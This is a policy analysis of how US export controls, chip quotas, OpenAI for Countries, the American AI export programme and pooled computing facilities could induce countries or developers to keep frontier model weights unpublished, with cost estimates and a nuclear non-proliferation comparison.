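Chips avoid the main weakness of hosted access, because a supplier can't switch them off once it has delivered them. In January 2025 the United States announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to ration its best AI chips worldwide and give more to countries and companies that accepted certain conditions. These included storing model weights securely and aligning with American export controls. The plan left everyone free to publish weights, so it isn't a precedent for paying states not to publish them.

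The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS feared that advanced models would help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, but expected large benefits if vetted organisations used them securely. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also identified a commercial aim, to get businesses around the world to adopt American standards.

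### Three groups of countries

| Group | Examples | Advanced chips | Weights of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Almost unrestricted | Mostly exempt from licensing |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Switzerland, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates | A fixed quota for each country | BIS would normally refuse a licence |
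| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | BIS would normally refuse a licence | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

The quota for a middle-group country covered 2025 to 2027. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts it at 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, which would cost roughly $1.25 billion. Smaller buyers could each get the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these chips didn't count towards the quota.

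The rule that BIS (2025) issued offered two ways to get more chips. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could have its country's quota raised by up to 100%, and data-centre operators could apply for approval as "validated end users". An operator from an allied country needed only one approval to build almost anywhere, but had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

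An operator from a middle-group country needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. It could then install about 100,000 H100 equivalents there in the first year, and the limit rose to 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS set these limits about 12 months behind what it thought frontier training would need. An approved operator's chips didn't count towards the country's quota, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Approval therefore mattered much more than the quota for a country with large ambitions, since with two such operators it could have had about 690,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, nearly 14 times its basic quota.

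### What approved operators had to do

Approved operators had to meet the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor certify this every year. Server rooms could have no windows. Operators needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. They also had to vet staff, report their chips to BIS twice a year, and stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from China.

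Operators had to store the most advanced weights on machines that held no other organisation's data. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights, so that a thief couldn't copy them unnoticed. They needed BIS's permission to train a model outside the allied group if it was above the rule's threshold.

These conditions would be useful in a deal that let a holdout keep private copies of its weights. But they were meant to stop theft and smuggling, and owners could still publish their weights. The security conditions end by stating that nothing in them should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

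Whether the extra chips counted as an inducement depended on the restrictions a country already faced. CSIS notes that parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, so the rule gave them new ways to buy. Other middle-group countries had faced no restrictions, so for them the rule was closer to a sanction that they could partly escape by accepting conditions.

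### The control on exporting weights

The rule also created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) reports that BIS didn't believe any model yet met the conditions for control. The category also covered weights that foreign developers trained on chips subject to American export law. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this, or that all foreign developers would know about it.

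There were three main exemptions:

- Any model whose weights its developer had published.
- A closed model built from published weights, if the additional training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.
- A closed model less powerful than the best published one.

BIS explained that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently" outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the open ones available, because nobody had a reason to smuggle out a model if they could download a better one. The reasoning about weaker models is convincing. The judgement about publication dates from a week before DeepSeek published R1, when open models were much worse at hacking than they are now, and officials might well decide differently today. A ban on publication would also have faced a constitutional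 challenge, since American courts have often treated computer code as protected speech.

### How the exemptions could reward release

A developer in India that had trained a model above the threshold on American chips would have needed a licence to supply the closed weights to customers in Brazil, and BIS would normally have refused one. The developer could have published the weights without a licence. CSIS argues that this gave middle-group countries a reason to favour open models.

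It also explains why few developers could have taken advantage of this. Most would have had to rent the computing power, and the rule warned cloud companies that they might be liable if a customer later exported controlled weights illegally. A cloud company couldn't be sure before training that the customer would publish the weights, so it might have refused the job. CSIS adds that middle-group countries probably lacked enough chips of their own. But if an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 50,000 of them could reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The quota was therefore large enough for one such model, provided a government gave most of the chips to a single developer.

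The exemption for weaker closed models could also reward release, because it expanded whenever someone published a stronger model. BIS compared the computation used to train a closed model with the computation needed to match the best published model on widely used tests. If matching that model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, an American firm would need a licence to export a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶. If DeepSeek then published a model that would take 4 × 10²⁶ to match, the firm would no longer need one. By late 2026, with open models only a few months behind on general ability, the control would have applied to little more than the newest closed models.

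These rewards were probably small. The rule didn't restrict API access, so closed developers could serve Indian or Brazilian customers without exporting any weights. Only a firm that needed to install its model on foreign machines would have gained much from releasing the weights.

### A clause that would have bought restraint

The part of the rule that offered extra chips for government assurances could have included a promise about publication. It might have read like this:

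*A country may buy a further 50,000 H100 equivalents in each year in which no developer based there, and no developer using these chips, publishes a model that exceeds the best already published on agreed tests of hacking and biological ability.*

The country would have to receive more chips than it could get without the promise, or it would gain nothing by promising. The clause would have to bind the government, because one operator's promise wouldn't stop another firm in the same country from publishing. It should also apply only to models stronger than those already public, and BIS had already devised a way to compare them for its third exemption. Models would need to be tested before release, since BIS could withhold the next year's chips after a breach but couldn't recall the weights.

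Such a clause would cost the American government almost no money, because the recipient country would still pay for the chips. If that country valued each chip at $35,000 and could buy it for $25,000, permission to buy 50,000 would be worth $500 million to it. The main risk is that the country could use the chips to train a stronger model and publish it after the deal ended.

The more serious problem is that the middle group contained few likely holdouts. China was in the embargoed group, so the rule offered it nothing. France and South Korea, whose developers publish weights, were among the allies and could already buy almost as many chips as they liked. The United Arab Emirates might have been worth asking, since its institutes have published open models and one of its companies was planning 5 gigawatts of data centres across the Middle East. But most of the group had no frontier weights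 to release, so a promise not to release them would have achieved little.

### Would rationing have pushed countries towards China?

Critics of the rule most often argued that countries that couldn't get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. Malaysia had the most to lose, because its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 megawatts in 2027. Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy, resented being placed in the middle group.

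The usual reply is that China had little to sell. In early 2025, CSIS put Huawei's chips one to two generations behind Nvidia's. It cited a forecast that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's AI chips by the end of that year, while American companies would install 14.3 million chips at home, and that the American companies' chips would be more powerful. China would want most of its chips for itself, and Liang Wenfeng said in 2026 that they were still scarce. Data centres in the middle group that had loans to repay would more likely have rented their space to American cloud companies, whose customers would then have found it expensive to leave.

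This is a good reply about chips in the short run, but it doesn't cover models. A country that can't train its own model can download Qwen or DeepSeek and run it on whatever hardware it has. CSIS expected chip rationing to push countries towards cheap, efficient open models, supplied mainly by China. If so, the rule would have made it more expensive to pay Chinese developers not to release their weights.

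BIS fixed the quotas in total processing power, so a quota of 50,000 H100s would cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. CSIS also complained that the quotas would shrink in this way as chips improved, which is slightly misleading because a country could do the same amount of computing with either. But frontier developers would keep adding computing power, so a country with a fixed quota would fall further behind. A government that agreed not to release weights in exchange for a fixed number of chips could expect to fall behind in the same way.

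### Rescission

BIS had presented the quotas as a three-year roadmap that would give the industry predictability, but the plan lasted only four months. Cheung and Wang note that the new administration withdrew it two days before companies had to start complying on May 15, 2025. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) reports that BIS promised not to enforce the rule and to issue a replacement.

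CSIS and Gibson Dunn both expected much of the AI Diffusion Rule to survive the change of president, but it did not. A foreign government that had cut ties with Chinese suppliers to earn a larger chip quota would have gained nothing by doing so. A promise of future chips is about as easy to revoke as hosted access to a model.

The rule remained on the books for another 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). By then the US government preferred to promote American AI abroad through an export programme. Cheung and Wang conclude that it has no legal tool for controlling weights, although the June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that officials are willing to stretch the powers they have.

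### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The new rule mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company based in Macau or an embargoed country. The data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such a company later, and data centres already serving one have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

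Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. US-based companies are exempt if they file reports. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that BIS used a procedure that let it skip the usual public consultation before the rule took effect. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

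BIS lists the dangers it wants to prevent, including better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but doesn't mention open release. The new rule may still be more useful for inducements than the old one, because it covers the firms most likely to hold out. BIS will consider remote-access licences case by case, so it could license a Malaysian data centre to serve Moonshot for as long as Moonshot kept its newest weights closed. If Moonshot published them, the data centre could cut it off the same day. Chinese firms clearly want such capacity, and CSIS cites a forecast that ByteDance alone would lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027.

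BIS could also let Moonshot use the chips only to serve customers, not to train models. Moonshot is short of capacity, so this would replace some of the foreign business it would lose by staying closed. But it would also free some of Moonshot's other chips for training, which the rule is supposed to prevent. Chinese firms could rent these chips without a licence until November, so Beijing would probably see the offer as a ransom.

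Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented computing power could be one. However, not everyone in Washington wants fewer open models. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, written for the research organisation RAND, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) recommend more support for American open models and incentives for firms to license them permissively. If Washington followed that advice while paying Chinese firms to stay closed, Beijing could reasonably suspect that the offer was about market share.

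## What do OpenAI for Countries and the US export programme ask in return?

After withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, which rationed access to American AI, the US government began helping American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. OpenAI makes similar offers to governments through OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI and the US government both want something in return, but nothing they have announced requires a recipient to keep model weights closed.

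### What OpenAI offers

OpenAI for Countries began in May 2025 as part of Stargate, OpenAI's project with Oracle and SoftBank to build very large data centres in the United States. OpenAI (2025) promised to help partner countries build data centres at home, where they could keep their data. It would also adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and invest in a national start-up fund alongside local investors. In return, the countries would invest in expanding Stargate, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

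Partners don't receive the weights. Ten days after the launch, OpenAI added that nobody would get access to its models without its direct approval. It would also assess each new model before installing it, since some might be too risky for certain locations. A country could therefore help pay for a data centre and OpenAI could still decline to run its newest model there. OpenAI can also cut off access to models it has already installed, though its Jason Kwon told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI would provide the engine and countries the steering.

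Partners' commitments vary widely. Chile joined in November 2026 to explore using AI in its science ministry, train civil servants and help start-ups. The agreement isn't binding, doesn't commit anyone to invest or buy, and leaves each side's contribution to be decided later (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus, normally a paid service. In Argentina, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent to explore a large data centre, and OpenAI might buy some of the centre's capacity. OpenAI is also working with South Korea's science ministry to expand computing power there.

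The project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is much further along. In May 2025 OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several other firms announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models now run on chips inside the country. Officials there use them to check food import applications against the rules, though a person makes the final decision. In the other countries above, OpenAI has mostly agreed to provide software, training or help with planning.

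### The US government's menu

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. According to the law firm Baker Botts, its stated goal is to advance American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. It is now named the American SI Exports Program because the administration has started calling AI "Super Intelligence".

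Companies apply to the US export programme in groups to sell a "full-stack" package. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists five layers every package must include: chips and other infrastructure, data, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or farming. An American company must lead the group. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and Americans should own and control at least 51% of the company behind the model. A foreign open model can qualify if an American firm installs and supports it, but the Commerce Department won't accept one from a Chinese developer.

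American diplomats then present the chosen packages to foreign buyers as options. The sellers get introductions to foreign officials, faster reviews of their export licences and referrals for federal financing. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* lists the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency as the likely sources of this financing. The Commerce Department doesn't guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale.

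The Commerce Department had received 78 applications when the first round closed on June 30. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that David Fogel, an assistant commerce secretary, told Congress this was about three times what officials had expected. But *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, cites former Commerce officials who thought the number was far lower than expected. In November the department chose 33 groups, including one led by the software company Salesforce. A second phase, which opened on November 30, lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

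The two schemes overlap. OpenAI is an "anchor partner" of the government's programme, which supports its agreement with Chile.

### What recipients have to do

Almost all the rules in the export programme apply to sellers. Buyers may take only part of a package, and the call for proposals doesn't require them to give up Chinese products elsewhere. Lawfare pointed out that the administration hadn't said whether a country building on American technology could use Chinese models too. GPPi warns that Washington could later demand more, for example by selling restricted chips or models only to countries that buy everything else from American firms.

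Large chip exports to the Gulf come with clearer conditions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to allow up to 300,000 advanced chips into Qatar by the end of 2028. That is six times the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a country, and the chips are newer and faster. Qatar's national AI company can have 100,000 of them, and American companies will use the rest in data centres they operate there. The deal requires controls on physical and remote access to the chips and checks on customers. BIS will monitor compliance.

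| | OpenAI for Countries | US export programme | Qatar chip deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Data centres, adapted ChatGPT, start-up funds, training | American AI systems, possibly with federal loans and faster licences | Up to 300,000 advanced chips |
| Obligation | Investment in Stargate under the original plan; none so far for Chile | Payment for whatever the country buys | Secure the chips and check customers |
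| Penalty for leaving | None announced, but OpenAI can end the service | None announced, but sellers can end hosted services and support | None announced, but BIS can refuse to license further chips |
| Term on releasing weights | None announced | None in the call for proposals | None announced |

The signed contracts may include terms that the announcements leave out. But a government's promise to stop its developers from publishing models would be a major concession, and one side would probably have mentioned it.

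### What the United States gets instead

The United States mainly gets market share. Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026) describes the strategy as a bet on putting American technology deep inside other countries' digital infrastructure. Switching will be expensive for a health ministry that has trained its staff on one company's system and connected its records to it.

The government also wants to displace Chinese suppliers. Commerce favours packages for markets where the buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a rival such as China. Even a country that has already decided to buy American may therefore attract more help by inviting a Chinese bid.

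OpenAI's principles add a third aim, political alignment. They include building an international coalition to promote American AI and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in the United States. A partner that invests in Stargate contributes to both, and could lose money if relations with Washington get worse.

Displacing Chinese suppliers could indirectly affect open release, but the direction is unclear. If American systems win over people who would have downloaded Kimi or Qwen, Chinese developers will gain fewer users by publishing, so they would accept a smaller payment not to publish. But American packages also compete with Chinese hosted services, and a Chinese firm that can't sell hosted access in Brazil has no Brazilian sales to lose by publishing. Free weights may be its only way into that market.

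Lawfare offers some support for the second possibility, arguing that American efforts to deny China technology pushed the country to build a cheap, open alternative and give it away. On OpenRouter, Chinese open models went from less than 2% of tokens in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Chinese models also got much better over that period, so restrictions can explain only part of the rise. The export programme is too new to have had much effect either way.

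### The case for the programme and against it

The administration sees the programme as part of a contest with China. Fogel told Congress it was "a race America has to win". William Kimmitt, who runs the International Trade Administration, wants the next generation of AI infrastructure to use American technology, standards and values, and expects the exports to support well-paid jobs. The security argument for the programme is that American companies can watch for misuse of the models they host.

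Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the US government should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. GPPi raises the same problem, since American AI companies seem to find foreign customers without help. This matters even more if the programme is used as an inducement, because a country has no reason to make a promise about weights if it can buy the same system at the same price without one. The government would have to offer something extra, such as a cheap loan or a licence it would otherwise refuse.

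Others say the programme neglects countries' wish to control their own AI. The administration argues that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, which in practice means American technology. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, replies that countries would rather define sovereignty for themselves. In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries endorsed "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. CNAS suggests subsidising cloud services that hide a customer's data even from the cloud company, and favouring export packages that include local firms. An American company in Honduras, for example, worked through the state telecoms operator.

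CNAS is less sympathetic to rules that keep all data inside a country. Iranian strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres in the UAE, and UAE data laws had limited the use of backups abroad. A government that requires local hosting to guard against an American cut-off may therefore lose the service if its data centres are attacked.

CNAS also wants the menu to include American open models, provided that testers first check them for dangerous abilities. This is a sensible way to compete with Qwen, and would do little harm if the models were weaker than those already public. But it would make it harder to persuade others to agree to withhold weights. South Korea, for example, could reasonably ask why it should keep its best model closed while American diplomats were promoting open ones.

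The June order that suspended Anthropic's models gave critics another argument. Brookings accused the administration of wrecking its own export strategy. Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected the order to make much of the world lean at least slightly more towards Chinese open models.

The Foreign Commercial Service, which runs the export programme abroad, has about 200 staff and works at only a third of American diplomatic posts, though Fogel said these cover 95% of the world economy. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance reports that many experts doubt the government can carry out a complicated AI strategy abroad. It adds that charities are already arranging deals between American developers and poorer countries.

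### Which countries could promise anything useful?

A promise from Chile never to publish a frontier model would be worthless, because Chile can't train one. The same is true of Malta and of most countries likely to buy through the export programme. The developers whose releases matter most are Chinese, and the programme excludes China.

A country that only hosts data centres could make a different promise. If Argentina's data centre goes ahead, the government could require its operator to refuse any customer that publishes frontier weights. This wouldn't stop a developer with its own chips, but it could raise the cost of training for one that has to rent them.

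Commerce could also use an exception in its rules that lets a foreign "national champion" supply the model in a package for the champion's home country. For example, GPPi suggests that the French developer Mistral could join American chip and cloud companies to sell in France. Commerce decides case by case whether this serves the national interest, so it could ask Mistral to keep its strongest weights closed in return for approval. Mistral would probably refuse, because many French customers chose it so they could run its models themselves, and it can already sell to them without Commerce's help.

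### The UAE as a test case

The UAE, a close partner of the US, buys American technology on a large scale and also trains models. A state institute in Abu Dhabi has published the Falcon models since 2023. In September 2025 the emirate's AI university and G42 publicly released K2 Think, which they had built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This does not seem to have deterred OpenAI, which in November 2026 signed a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary, Inception42, to bring its models to Emirati government, businesses and schools.

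The UAE has accepted conditions before. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it was building with American chips. Washington issued the first licences for those chips that October, once the UAE had firm plans for the matching investment. A condition on weights could work the same way, with BIS licensing each batch of chips only if the UAE had kept its promise so far. The government would have to make the promise, since a contract with G42 wouldn't bind the institute behind Falcon or the university.

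Emirati developers could keep publishing models like K2 Think under such a deal, because it need only cover models more dangerous than those already public. The UAE could keep private copies of the models it withheld. It would lose the prestige of one day publishing the world's best open model, but it has a growing financial interest in closed models. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds are discussing joining a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI, whose profits would suffer if free models kept getting better.

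Washington might therefore have to offer little for the promise, which is also worth little at present. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that an Emirati developer would publish a model three months ahead of every other open model, and that the release would cause $1 billion of harm in each of those months. The promise would then be worth 3% of $3 billion, or $90 million a year. That is probably too little to justify selling chips that Washington would otherwise withhold, but the promise is still worth asking for in a deal that Washington intends to sign anyway.

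The chips could also raise the 3% chance of a dangerous release. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Together these could carry out 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling weights, in about a month. If more chips raised the chance to 30%, a promise not to release weights would be worth $900 million a year. By then the UAE would know it could charge for the promise, so the United States would do better to make it a condition before delivering the chips than to buy it afterwards.

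The main obstacle may be that Washington cares more about export sales than about a promise not to release weights. If the UAE refused to make that promise and threatened to buy from Huawei, American officials would probably drop the condition, because the purpose of the export programme is to win such sales.

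## Could shared computing facilities and technical cooperation buy restraint?

OpenAI for Countries and the American export programme offer foreign governments systems that American companies control. Governments could instead pool their money to build a shared computing centre or laboratory. Each member would get computing time or access to the models trained there, and would promise that no developer on its territory will publish the weights of any model above an agreed level of ability.

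Suppose ten countries each pay $1 billion a year for such a centre. None of them could train a frontier model for that sum, but they could take turns using all the centre's chips. If each country values its access at $1.5 billion a year, the inducement is worth only $500 million a year, because a country that leaves also stops paying its $1 billion. Free-riding is harder than with a cash payment, since a country that contributes nothing gets no computing time, though it still benefits from the members' restraint.

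### What the proposals offer

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop AI for countries the market serves poorly. The proposal is modelled partly on Gavi, which pools money to buy vaccines for poorer countries. The paper also suggests, more speculatively, that access could reward countries for regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military use. A promise not to publish model weights could be rewarded in the same way.

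Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that only one laboratory in the world be allowed to train models above a set size. Members would make their cloud companies block larger training runs and would deny chips to countries that stayed out. The laboratory would first share scientific discoveries, such as new medicines. If it could make general models safe, it would later share the profits from them too.

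*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and large AI companies, with the computers located in the United States. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that paid more got more technology and earlier access. He also proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement, which would let countries buy the best chips only if inspectors found that they regulated frontier AI properly.

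The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of an American non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to halt its development. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the team says members could attract other countries by offering computing time for socially useful projects and helping poorer members with costs. Members would also cut off chip supplies to countries that hadn't joined and ban imports of their AI services.

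| Proposal | What members get | What they promise | Who controls the weights or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Cheaper, better-adapted AI and training in its use | Nothing in the basic version; possibly stricter regulation | The partnership, or developers under contract to it |
| MAGIC | Discoveries, a share of profits and a say in research | To ban large training runs elsewhere | The laboratory, on an isolated site |
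| Allied partnership | Hosted access, or weights for a licensed national operator | Money, resources and strict security | Mainly the US government |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to buy advanced chips | To regulate frontier AI and accept inspection | Each country's own developers |
| MIRI treaty | Supervised computing time and technical help | To halt work towards superintelligence | Each member, with its chips in monitored clusters |

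These bargains mostly restrict training, which would also prevent open release but require a much larger sacrifice from members. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Belfield says OpenAI used for GPT-4. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a similar plan that would reserve training above 10²³ operations for a joint laboratory. A member of either scheme would have to give up developing its own frontier models. A pool that required only closed weights could let members keep training and selling models, so it could attract them with a smaller benefit.

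The proposals also differ on China. Hausenloy and colleagues and the MIRI team both want China and the United States among the founders. Belfield thinks a joint Chinese-American project is neither feasible nor desirable because of the espionage risk. His partnership would therefore leave out the developers whose releases matter most, though he sees the Secure Chips Agreement as a way for China to regain access to chips.

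American control could also deter allies. In Belfield's partnership, the US government would make the final decisions and probably only consult its partners. Allies that used the models through an API would be as exposed to an American cut-off as they were in June 2026.

### What Europe is building together

Europe already pools computing power through EuroHPC, a joint venture of the EU, European governments and private partners. Its fastest machine, JUPITER in Germany, cost about €500 million and has roughly 24,000 AI chips. It is still among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

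In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build seven much larger "AI gigafactories". McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that each should have at least 100,000 advanced chips. Public funding would be €10 billion, and the Commission hopes investors will add €20 billion. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, found that governments had committed only about €1 billion, and the chips would still be American. The US government could therefore delay or block the project by refusing export licences.

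On December 2, seven countries launched a laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists the founders as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) says the laboratory will get 100 million hours of chip time a year.

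| Project | Funding | Computing power | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | About €500 million | About 24,000 chips | Already running |
| EFAI | Over €1 billion at first | Equal to about 11,400 chips running all year | Spring 2027 |
| Seven gigafactories | €30 billion sought | At least 700,000 chips in total | Mid-2028 |

These are small beside a leading developer's resources. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, nearly 90 times EFAI's allocation, and Google was only one of its suppliers. If EFAI's chips were H100s, a year of its computing time would be enough to train one model using about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the Diffusion Rule's threshold. EFAI may not try to build such a model, because its founders want it to explore new designs, such as models of the physical world.

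A gigafactory would be a more serious offer. With chips like Nvidia's GB300, it would have the computing power of about 385,000 H100s, more than the roughly 320,000 that BIS's limits implied a frontier training run would need by the end of 2026. But the gigafactories won't open until mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), and by then frontier training runs will need more computing power. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest run could need tens of millions of H100 equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Few countries could pay that alone, which strengthens the case for pooling, but €30 billion for seven separate sites also looks inadequate.

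Europe aims to depend less on foreign suppliers, which doesn't require closed weights. The Commission could still reserve subsidised computing time for developers that promised not to publish their most dangerous models. Using 10,000 chips for a year, at a full cost of $3 per chip per hour, would cost a developer about $263 million. If public money covered a third, the subsidy would be worth $88 million. That is less than the middle estimate of $126 million for keeping one Z.ai model closed for six months, but it might interest a smaller firm such as Mistral.

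### Computing power can create a holdout

Enough computing time to tempt a developer may also be enough to train a model worth publishing. A country with a tenth of one gigafactory's time could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, again assuming GB300s. It could keep its promise while it trained its engineers, then leave the pool and publish a model.

Suppose a developer has a 20% chance each year of publishing a model that would do $5 billion of harm, and a three-year deal reduces this to 2%. The deal avoids $2.7 billion of expected harm. But if what the developer learns at the shared centre raises the chance to 40% for three years after the deal ends, that adds $3 billion of expected harm, and the deal does more harm than good. If the chance stays at 40% for only two years, the added harm is $2 billion, and the deal has a net benefit of $0.7 billion before counting the cost of the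 computing time.

The objection that shared computing could help recipients build dangerous models is strongest for countries that can't yet train frontier models, since they have nothing dangerous to publish without that help. It is weaker for developers that already can, because a little more computing power changes less for them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle-sized countries can't match the United States or China alone but can preserve some independence by working together. If they succeeded, their joint laboratory could itself refuse to withhold its weights.

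A shared centre has an advantage over selling chips to each member because a country that leaves loses the use of the hardware, though it keeps its engineers' experience and any weights they have taken home.

### Limits on what members can do

The centre could prevent publication most directly by keeping the weights. Members would train models there and use them through an API, but no readable copy of the weights would leave the building. Hausenloy and colleagues propose isolating sensitive systems from the internet and vetting staff strictly. A member would have more say over the centre than OpenAI's customers have over OpenAI, but it still couldn't run its models independently.

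If members could take weights home, the centre would need to control what they trained. It could give each member a monthly allowance of computing time and check for undeclared work. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for a secret training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the data on the chip. But members could combine their allowances, or do part of the training elsewhere. In one experiment Belfield cites, spreading the training of a small model across separate machines made it only 1.7 to 2.3 times slower.

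Slower connections between the chips in a shared computing centre would make large training runs harder, because these require thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model needs far fewer chips at once, so the centre could still serve hospitals and ministries. However, a member could also use the centre to improve an open model it had downloaded, which takes much less computing power than training one from scratch.

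Belfield also discusses chips that would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it. Any member could then veto a dangerous model, but it could also veto a commercial rival's model. Other chips would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a signed certificate. The pool could punish a breach quickly by withholding certificates, but few governments would want to depend on hardware that foreigners could switch off.

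The threat of expulsion works only if future access is worth more to the member than publishing model weights. Chips age quickly, which strengthens the threat because a country that loses its supply soon falls behind. The MIRI treaty would go further by requiring a departing country to help disable its large computing clusters over 12 months. A country that had decided to break its promise might refuse, and the other members would then need sanctions or sabotage to enforce the rule.

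### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, rests on a similar exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return the nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield models his chip agreement on the treaty, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites work by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick that considers the same bargain for AI.

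In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for differences such as industrial strength, rivalries and alliances, he found that countries with more agreements were more likely to seek or build a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, increased the risk. India, one of his case studies, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada supplied and that used American heavy water.

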